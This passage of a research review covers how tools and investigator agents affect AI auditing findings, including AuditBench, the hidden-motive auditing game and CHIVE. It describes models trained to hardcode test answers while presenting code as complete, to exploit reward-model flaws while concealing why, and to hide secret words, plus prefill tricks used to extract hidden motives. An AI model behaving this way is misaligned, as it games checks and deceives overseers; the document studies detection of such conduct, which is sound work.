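One problem is that agents use tools too little or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On document-trained targets, the scaffolded version reliably exposed behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. When the agent had prefilling, it often gave the target an opening it would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose.

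This is evidence against the strong view that methods decide findings, since a tool that nobody uses can't affect a conclusion. It fits better with the view that an agent's habits and expectations matter more. However, the agent's builders may have encouraged the neglect by instructing it not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists".

The way a technique was packaged also mattered. Scaffolded text completion uses the same technique as plain text completion, but it raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. In the scaffolded version, a helper model wrote varied prompts that the agent would not have written itself. The amount of work an agent must do to get a useful result from each technique can therefore matter more than which techniques it has.

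Tools can also distract the agent, which accounts for much of the trouble with Petri and honesty steering. Most tools helped on document-trained targets with the milder confession training, but the agent did 5 percentage points worse with Petri than with chat alone, and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

The third cause is that an agent may see the right evidence but fail to interpret it. Some targets pass a programming problem's tests by hardcoding the expected answers, then present the code as a complete solution. For one of these targets, the SAE's features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behavior. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't test for hardcoded answers.

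Another implanted behaviour makes a target much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents labelled it sycophancy. Petri scores sycophancy, so its list of traits may have suggested the label. Sycophancy is also one of the most discussed faults of chatbots, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily have been predisposed to that answer before reading anything. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the agent the same conversations without scores or summaries.

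These causes need different remedies. A better-designed tool might help with neglect, and removing a misleading tool would help with distraction. Neither change would do much for an agent that has the right evidence but mistakes it for something familiar.

### Which tools look best depends on the targets

Scaffolded text completion came first overall because it did extremely well on document-trained targets. The agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder confession training and 82.6% on those with the stricter kind. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on transcript-trained targets. The likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce some of their content when asked to continue a document.

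The effect of the tools also depended on the type of confession training. With the milder kind, white-box tools raised the average success rate on document-trained targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter kind, they lowered it relative to chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained targets and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. The hardest targets combined transcript training with the stricter confession training. On these, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

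Some people found the white-box results surprising because the confession training only penalised what the targets said and was not designed to disguise their activations. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the results a meaningful reason for pessimism about using white-box tools in audits. Another replied that the results mostly reflect the weakness of current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what access to a model's internals makes possible.

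Even an accident in training can affect what an investigator sees. In the first version of AuditBench, the model mistakenly wrote the user's part in an average of about 11% of the examples for the stricter confession training. Some targets then answered a question and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the investigations they checked, almost always with targets that had received the stricter training. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. Scaffolded black-box tools still performed best, and the success rate for chat alone fell from about 37% to 35.5%.

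In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked more closely at how a target's training affects what tools reveal. They made model organisms, which are targets with an implanted behaviour, from Llama 3.1 8B. Each was trained to have a medical bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An auditor running on Gemma 4 31B then investigated 163 of these models. It could question the target and, in some runs, use one of three white-box tools: honesty steering, an SAE, or the Jacobian lens, which is a relative of the logit lens.

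All three tools helped the auditor find the race bias, but honesty steering made its results worse for the age bias. A tool's usefulness therefore varied with the behaviour, even when the base model and general training approach were the same.

It also varied with how much the training had damaged the target's other abilities. Race-bias models that had kept more of their medical accuracy tended to give Jacobian-lens readings with more bias-related words (a correlation of 0.49), while gender-bias models that had kept more of their general chat quality tended to give readings with fewer (−0.40). Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 small models from an earlier project with harmless implanted quirks, and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

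These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them. But they make it risky to apply a ranking of tools from one group of artificial targets to a model whose problems arose in ordinary training. A tool that gives an agent useful leads in AuditBench could give it false ones elsewhere, or the reverse.

### Three accounts of one training run

Each target in AuditBench has one correct answer, but researchers often face more open questions, such as how a model changed during training, which can have many. Tools can then influence which of those correct answers an investigator reports, even if everything the investigator reports is true.

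In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of hypotheses about how a model's behaviour changed over 25 rounds of a single training run. The model was learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The researchers analysed 900 of its games.

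For the first source, language models summarised each game, summarised those summaries, and then proposed hypotheses about what had changed. For the second, the researchers ran the text of the games through a different model, Gemma 3, and used its SAE to look for features that became more or less common in the playing model's own messages and reasoning as training went on. For the third, a language model grouped related features into "meta-features".

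The summaries led mostly to hypotheses about strategy, such as that players increasingly formed alliances against Germany, became more aggressive in their diplomacy, and made fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The SAE features and meta-features led to hypotheses about details of language and reasoning, such as that the model took on the persona of Napoleon, gave itself royal titles, issued ultimatums, and interrupted its own reasoning to correct errors. The two sets of hypotheses are compatible, but someone who had only one would have a very different idea of what the training had done from someone who had only the other.

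Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how they set up the methods. The summaries covered entire games, while the SAE analysis covered only what the playing model wrote. The methods also used different language models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tools less cleanly than AuditBench does.

Which source of hypotheses scored best depended on the test. In one test, a judge model picked which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training, with and without being told a hypothesis. 90% of the meta-features were significant, compared with 45% of the single features and 21% of the hypotheses from summaries. Such short excerpts favour hypotheses about wording, because an alliance that develops over a whole game may not be visible in them. Three experts who had worked on the training preferred the hypotheses from summaries, rating 90% of them worth exploring, compared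 with 85% for meta-features and 63% for single features.

Both kinds of hypothesis did less well in a test with human volunteers. Knowing the hypothesis made people more accurate at telling early excerpts from late ones for 7 of 12 meta-features and 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries. For the rest, it made no difference or made people less accurate, even though experts had found most hypotheses of both kinds easy to apply.

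All three sources were fixed procedures that produced hypotheses and stopped. An investigator agent, unlike them, can notice a gap in its account and look for what is missing. The comparison is therefore good evidence that tools influence which ideas come up, but it doesn't show how far an agent would correct the imbalance. An agent would also need some reason to suspect that its account was incomplete, and a list of true and interesting findings doesn't provide one.

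### Stronger auditors

A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have used text completion more often or recognised that Petri's scenarios were a poor guide. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how builders package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with stronger agents. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors inside Petri. The task differed from AuditBench's because the auditors knew which behaviour to look for and had to create a situation that would bring it out. A panel of three other models then scored how strongly the target showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10.

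The researchers varied what material the auditor could consult. Some auditors had nothing extra. Some could browse the code of a real software project for inspiration. Others could read transcripts of the target taking a related test, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test. The largest effects were for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. These are the average scores over about 20 audits each:

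| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself with access to the codebase, a reader would have concluded that the target hardly ever cheats, whereas an audit with the transcripts would have suggested that it cheats badly. Much stronger auditors were clearly still influenced by what they had to work with.

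To test whether the transcripts helped by showing the auditor how that particular target behaves, Slater and colleagues ran the audits again with only the abstract, which contains no information about the target's behaviour. This reproduced most of the increase. The auditors had apparently picked up an idea of how to provoke reward hacking and made limited use of the evidence about the target. The workarounds were still real, so the higher scores weren't false, but they reflect the suggestion given to the auditor as much as how often the target would cheat in normal use.

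The codebase may have lowered the score by tying the auditor to one kind of software project and keeping it from inventing better scenarios, which would be a form of menu bias. Or it may have made the scenarios more realistic, and the target may cheat less when the work seems real. In that case, the lower score is more accurate. The judges rated the scenarios as more realistic with the codebase in the two pairs where the score fell, but those were also the only pairs where the score had much room to fall, so the ratings don't settle which explanation is right.

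With a second set of instructions for eliciting reward hacking, a collection of codebases again lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the scores for the study's other two behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy. For example, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebases lowered the sycophancy score for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised it for Grok 4.5 from 3.4 to 5.0.

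The researchers varied both the auditor's language model and the material it was given, so their results allow a rough comparison of whether tools or models matter more. In the original reward-hacking audits with no extra material, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Grok 4.5 raised the score by 2.2 points for one target and 3.1 for the other. Adding the transcripts and abstract raised it by 3.1 to 4.4 points, depending on the auditor-target pair. In this case, the material mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

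## Can an agent find a cause that its tools cannot show?

In AuditBench, an agent succeeded if it named a behaviour. Naming a cause can be much harder, because a single cause can produce dozens of behaviours without being visible in any of them. The auditing game with the chocolate recipes tests whether players can find such a cause, and both people and agents have played it with very different sets of tools.

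### One motive behind 52 habits

Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. The target in this game does whatever it has learned reward models score highly, even if its users would not want it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created it for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that present these flaws as the findings of a fictitious Oxford study. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for keeping quiet about why it did so.

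The target also exploited the other five flaws, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, and it picked up new ones. When a prompt contained a news article saying that reward models like code blocks, the target sometimes put a needless code block into its answer to an unrelated question. It did this more often than when the article attributed a similar preference to another group, such as mathematicians. These results are good evidence of a general motive, because a model that had only learned 47 habits would not be expected to pick up more.

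To win, human players had to attribute one of the target's odd habits, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, to the supposed flaws. They also had to identify more than 90% of the flaws. Identifying them is easy for anyone who has worked out the motive, because the target will describe the Oxford study and list all 52 flaws if asked about the study directly.

Four teams of people played the game first:

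| Team | What it could use | Total working time | Found the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 31 hours | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | 10 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Only the model's inputs and outputs | Over 70 hours | No |

The three successful teams all ended up at the planted documents. These made up 1 in 10,000 of the 4.5 million passages in the pretraining text, or about 450. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.)

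Team 1's time makes SAEs look better than they should. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. The researchers then made that person Team 1 and everyone else Team 2.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits. It noticed that the target rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy on average, but it had too many possible explanations. For instance, it could not rule out that somebody had trained each habit directly. The training data would have helped the team rule this out, because they contained no examples of some of the habits.

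### Anthropic's agent and its SAE

Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent, with tools that included chat, training-data search, and SAEs. The agent tends to fixate on early hypotheses, which is probably a particular handicap in this game because an investigator notices the target's habits first and can keep collecting them without getting closer to the motive. Human players had similar trouble. Two teams investigated why the target thought the year was 2025, and some players looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers it kept adding to its answers.

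Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on Anthropic's work, the combined investigation started from ten reports by single agents, each of which had taken three to eight hours. Pooling may have reduced the fixation, because a new agent reading ten reports has no early guess of its own to defend. Both success rates may be slightly too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

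Anthropic found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools, chiefly the SAE, and semantic search, which ranks passages of training text by how close they are in meaning to a query. But the SAE helped only if its own training text included the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents failed when given an SAE trained on text without them.

The reason lies in the part of an activation that the SAE's dictionary fails to capture, the error $e$:

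$$h = Dz + e$$

Suppose the target is writing a chocolate recipe, and its activation has components of strength 3 for chocolate and 2 for "reward models like this". If the dictionary has an entry for chocolate but nothing resembling the second concept, the SAE reports chocolate at strength 3 and the rest goes into the error. The error accounts for $2^2/(3^2+2^2) \approx 31\%$ of the activation's squared length. An agent that could see this figure would know that something was missing, though not what, but an agent that sees only the list of features would not know that anything was missing.

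An SAE learns its dictionary by reconstructing the activations from its training text. If a concept never appears in that text, an entry for it would not improve the reconstruction. Even if the SAE had a suitable entry, its label might be misleading, because without the planted documents, the passages that activate the entry most might be ordinary articles about AI research.

### Was the SAE a search engine?

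Because the SAE depended on the planted documents, it may have been only an elaborate way of searching for them. The player who won in 90 minutes had looked at which features were active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." Marks and colleagues later used a small open-source model to search for passages close in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the planted documents came up as the 20th closest passage. This search did not involve the target, so it could not have revealed anything about what was hidden in the target. The SAE may likewise have helped that player only by matching one text about AI behaviour with others.

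However, the SAE also worked in cases where semantic search usually failed. When the target said that wedding rings are often made of gold and needlessly added gold's atomic number, a feature for reward-model flaws ranked 18th out of a million in total activity, although nothing in that answer resembles a document about reward models. Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even when the user had asked an ordinary question. Marks and colleagues knew which features to look for, so an investigator who didn't might have overlooked them. Still, this is decent evidence that the SAE detected something in the target that a text search could not.

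The SAE therefore combined information from the target's activations, which determined which feature was active, and the planted documents, which provided the feature and its meaning. An auditor of a real model might have the activations but not the documents, if the cause of a problem never appears in writing or if nobody knows which documents to include.

### A tool that could name the motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text without the planted documents, then gave them to an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it did not know about the published auditing game and so could not recall the answer. The auditor and its scaffold differed from those in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, so the two experiments' success rates are not comparable.

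The auditor could always talk to the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied whether it also had the NLA, the SAE and a search tool, and which training data it could search.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Made it possible to find the motive | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No improvement, as search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
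| All training data | More successes | No reliable improvement |

The 12% to 15% success rate above is for auditors that had the NLA but no training data to search. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found passages that described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". Auditors using the SAE found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The NLA helped auditors see what the habits had in common, though it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

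The SAE's readings were accurate, so an auditor that relied on them would have reported true facts about the target but missed the cause. This is close to what we would expect if methods decide findings. Jonas and Kording's analyses of the microprocessor also produced true findings that explained little.

One reason to be careful with the comparison is that the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the planted documents. According to Marks and colleagues, the target mentions reward-model flaws in 2.4% of the texts it writes from an empty prompt. A copy might mention them whatever activation it receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA brought out the target's hidden knowledge. That would still be useful in an audit, since auditors can copy the model they are investigating, but it isn't the same as reading the motive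 from one activation. Applying the same NLA to activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

Second, the choice of layer mattered. The researchers trained both tools on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so it had the same limitation as the SAE. This is some evidence that the NLA's passages depended on the activations and not only on its weights. But the researchers chose a good layer using knowledge of the answer, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

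Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which reports won. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from the target's internals, because the earlier version undervalued reports that did not cite training data. The change was reasonable, but a report could now win largely by citing NLA passages, which are sometimes false. An NLA's success in this game may also not carry over to behaviours that nobody implanted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that activation-reading tools did not improve agents' performance on such behaviours.

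### More data, fewer correct answers

Auditors that could search only the pretraining text won more often than auditors that could search all the training data, even though both groups had access to the planted documents. This is the experiment's most striking result, because a careful reasoner should not do worse with extra data it can ignore.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the difference to the auditor's strong prior belief. It seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, in which a model learns how to respond to users, so it mainly searched the data from those stages. When it had only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" or a similar phrase and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

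Searching the wrong data could make an auditor much less likely to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the auditor has time for ten searches, and each search of the pretraining text has an independent 30% chance of finding a planted document. If it runs all ten there, its chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$. If it runs nine on the later data, which contains no planted documents, its chance is 30%.

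The assumption was reasonable, since a chatbot's habits often come from later training. It was also partly right about this target, because the later data contain many examples of the 47 rewarded habits. An auditor searching those data would find recipes with unnecessary chocolate and could correctly conclude that the target had learned the habit from them, but this explanation would leave out the motive. The best clue that something was missing would have been a habit of the target's that did not appear in the later data, such as the verses about the poem.

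This result depended on both the tools and the prior belief. The auditor presumably had the same belief in both conditions, so the difference came from the tools. But the larger set of tools did harm only because the belief led the auditor to the wrong ones. If the cause had been in the later data, removing those data would have made it impossible to find. Someone who builds an agent without knowing the answer therefore cannot use this result to decide which data to remove. They could instead require the agent to run some searches on every stage of training before it settles on one.

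The NLA helped when the auditor could search all the data, perhaps because a passage that mentions reward models suggests what to search for. It did not help when the auditor had only the pretraining text, because the auditor was already searching for the right thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA almost a distraction in that case.

Extra data had also harmed the earlier SAEs, but by making the tool itself worse, whereas in the search experiment the tool was fine and the auditor used it badly. Marks and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on pretraining text had better features for reward-model flaws than SAEs trained on a mixture of data from all three stages, even though 96.6% of the mixture was pretraining text. They suspect that adding even a few conversations causes separate features to merge into a vague "assistant" feature. The reading-group notes also report that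 Anthropic's agent was far less successful when its interpretability tools used data from every stage.

### Oracles with blind spots

An activation oracle can use any word, so it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary as an SAE is, but it can still learn not to report a particular concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it had to avoid saying. They then trained activation oracles on activations from different models and asked the oracles to identify the secret words.

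It would be natural to expect an oracle to do best on the model it was trained to read, but it did much worse:

| Model that the oracle learned to read | Named the exact word | Named the word or something closely related |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for targets that were trained only on the game and would give hints. The differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about the secret. Those targets' words were also harder for every oracle to recover.

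Simple classifiers could still identify the secret word from the oracle's internal activations, and the logit lens showed that the oracle suppressed the word while producing its answer. This is probably because traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question. Mentioning the word would almost never have led to a correct answer, so the oracle may have learned to disregard it.

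An investigator agent would have difficulty detecting this gap, because training an oracle on the model under investigation seems sensible and the oracle would still answer other questions well. If the agent asked about the one concept that is always active in the target, it would get a fluent but wrong answer. The agent's best protection would be a second oracle trained on the original model, or a different kind of tool, such as a classifier.

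The NLA in the auditing game did not have this blind spot for reward models, even though it started as a copy of a model trained to conceal its motive. Evidently, training a tool on its target can help or hurt, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which it has done.

### A vocabulary that can grow

An agent can avoid the limits of a fixed dictionary by building its own concepts. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares SAEs and activation oracles to a "lossy database", because training compresses a large collection of examples and loses whatever was poorly represented in it. The paper's agent, HARP, runs on GPT-4o-mini and searches the examples directly. Its database holds 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each stored with the text around it.

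HARP receives an activation $a$ without the text that produced it. It retrieves the most similar activations in the database, reads their texts, and looks for a common theme, such as music. It then averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction $u$ of length 1, and removes that direction from the original:

$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$$

Finally, it searches again with $a'$. Suppose an activation has strength 5 for music and 2 for law, in directions at right angles. Its similarity is $5/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.93$ to a pure music activation and 0.37 to a pure law activation, so the first search returns texts about music. After HARP removes the music component, only the law component remains, and the second search returns legal texts. The agent can therefore find weaker concepts that a list of the strongest signals might leave out.

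On passages from Wikipedia and summaries of US congressional bills, HARP identified more of the main themes than an SAE or an activation oracle did. It was also the best at working out whether a model had been trained to assume that its user was male or female, with 94% accuracy compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE. In a version of the secret-word game, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. HARP searched the database only once per question, which suggests that much of what the oracle does on this task is retrieval.

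HARP's database also had gaps. At first it contained so little legal text that the agent could not tell what the congressional bills were about. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of other legal documents and the agent's performance recovered, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining. But they knew the passages were about legislation. An agent that sees only the activation has less reason to suspect a gap, because a search for the most similar examples always returns something, even if nothing in the database is very similar. HARP can check how much of an activation its concepts leave unexplained, and a large unexplained part would at least give the agent a reason to keep looking.

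In the auditing game, HARP would probably face the same difficulty as the SAE. It might well retrieve the planted documents if its database contained them, but otherwise it would have to rely on other writing about AI. It also relies on averages, differences and projections, so it cannot express a concept that no single direction or small set of directions captures, or a computation that takes place over several layers. Such tools could find the chocolate-loving target's motive because it has features of its own, but other causes may not have them.

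### What an agent can recover by asking

An agent that can talk to the target is not limited to any tool's vocabulary. Team 4's failure shows how hard it can be to find the motive this way, but Marks and colleagues later showed that it was possible in principle. They had the target complete texts, such as a passage that broke off just before naming the root cause of an assistant's strange behaviours. The target revealed crucial information about reward-model flaws in 11.4% of its continuations, compared with 0.2% of conversations in which it spoke as the assistant.

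An investigator who took 20 independent samples at each of these rates would have very different chances of seeing the information at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.114)^{20} \approx 91\% \qquad\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.002)^{20} \approx 4\%$$

Prefilling also worked. Team 3 began the target's reply with a fake private note about what it should not mention, then sampled hundreds of replies. When Marks and colleagues examined this method, 11% of the replies mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, although they had trained the target to resist such tricks. An investigator then needs only to notice a reference to the Oxford study and ask about it.

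Investigators can still miss evidence that appears in the output. Team 3 also had the target write from an empty prompt, but missed the brief mentions of reward-model flaws in the results. These methods may also work unusually well on this target because the planted documents describe its motive explicitly. A model that developed a similar motive without reading about it might have no such description to repeat.

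Even then, an agent could test the motive if it thought of it. It could make up a new preference, attribute it to reward models in one conversation and to mathematicians in another, and see whether the target adopts it more often in the first. Marks and colleagues used this test, which requires only chat, to check that their training had worked. So when the SAE has no entry for the cause, an agent can't read it off a list, but it can still guess the cause and confirm the guess. In practice, auditors with neither an NLA nor the training data hardly ever did this.

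## Do tool readings add evidence or only suggest stories?

An agent can get the right idea from a tool and still have little reason to believe it. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, a judge with access to the answer could confirm that auditors with an NLA had named the true motive. Someone investigating an ordinary model has no such judge and must decide how much a tool's reading should raise their confidence in a cause.

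Karvonen and colleagues measured this for behaviours that nobody had implanted. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to find its cause. They then checked whether agents with interpretability tools predicted the results of those experiments better than agents that only read the conversation.

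### Finding causes by editing the prompt

CHIVE runs a target model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question to test for it. Another model applies this question to responses throughout the investigation. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour has changed. An investigation costs about $2 and usually includes 10 to 15 of these experiments. The agent then reports a cause, and a judge model scores how well the experiments support the report.

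One user had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies max by a random fraction, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, only 1 of 30 responses had the mistake.

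Gemma seems to have treated max as the upper limit because of the names. The agent also tested other explanations. When it removed the rest of the script, the error rate stayed at about 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. When it added a comment explaining what the parameters really do, the rate fell only to about 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they dropped everything in between. The gap protects the labels from sampling noise. If the real rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of

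$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points, so chance alone will very rarely produce a change of 50.

The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the investigator agent chose to test. Only the measured results count as right answers. The agent's written explanations are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues think many of them are partly wrong.

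### Predicting the results with and without tools

A predictor agent receives the conversation and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations (an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE). No predictor can edit the prompt or steer the target, because that would amount to running the experiment.

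These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
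| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Results didn't improve when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls and more readings per call, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night rewriting the prompts and settings for each tool.

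### Readings that changed answers

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. In more than four in five of these changes, it switched to predicting that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Testing only on false claims would have made the NLA look like a real improvement.

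The likely reason is that the predictor looked for a link between the edited feature and the behaviour, did not find one in the readings, and took this as evidence against the claim. But the readings hardly ever mention such links even when they exist. For 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA passages for only 3, or 0.6%. Reading the passages for every token, rather than only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to just 1.2%. If 99.4% of true claims come with no explicit statement, then its absence should lower a probability of 50% to no less than

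$$\frac{0.994}{0.994 + 1} \approx 49.8\%$$

An agent that lowers its estimate much further for this reason shows menu bias, because it treats a limit of the tool as a fact about the target.

In one conversation from an earlier run, reading NLA passages made the predictor's estimate worse. Gemma had to use tools for the streaming site Twitch, and it looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave a 56% chance that changing this default would change the behaviour. It then read NLA passages about famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had simply thought of one, and lowered its estimate to 32%. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

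In another case, the predictor drew a correct conclusion from what the NLA passages left out. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA passages didn't mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor inferred that the reminder would have no effect. It lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

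The readings also contained weaker hints. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. By itself, a hint should therefore raise a probability of 50% to about 61%. But adding the hints to the predictions made from the conversation alone changed the score by only 0.001. For an agent that has already read the conversation, the value of a reading depends on the ratio

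$$\frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{cause},\ \text{conversation})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{no cause},\ \text{conversation})}$$

which can be close to 1 even if the reading would have been informative to someone who had seen nothing else.

This probably explains much of the contrast with auditing games. When researchers implant a secret word or a hidden motive, a tool may show a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an agent can recognise it as out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, so a reading that shows it may only repeat what the agent has already read.

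### Could the agent have guessed the cause anyway?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which an agent can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the NLA research came out, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For example, one model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus 4.1 guessed this cause first in nine out of ten attempts.

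These are only four cases, and someone who describes a behaviour with its cause in mind may include details that point to it. The hidden motive behind the chocolate recipes is also a clear counterexample, since auditors seldom thought of it without help. Still, an agent that can list likely causes of a behaviour by itself mainly needs a way to choose between them, and the tools in CHIVE did not provide one.

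Fluent explanations can make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to judge the same kind of claim. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled the strongest models, though they helped weaker ones.

### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy. Anyone who can run the target can answer these questions without an NLA by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Tools matter more when no clean edit can answer the question, such as whether a model privately suspected it was in a test and behaved better as a result.

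The behaviours in CHIVE were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and strange choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more clearly, which would give a tool more to find. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and activation patching. They don't know how well a perfect predictor could do, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

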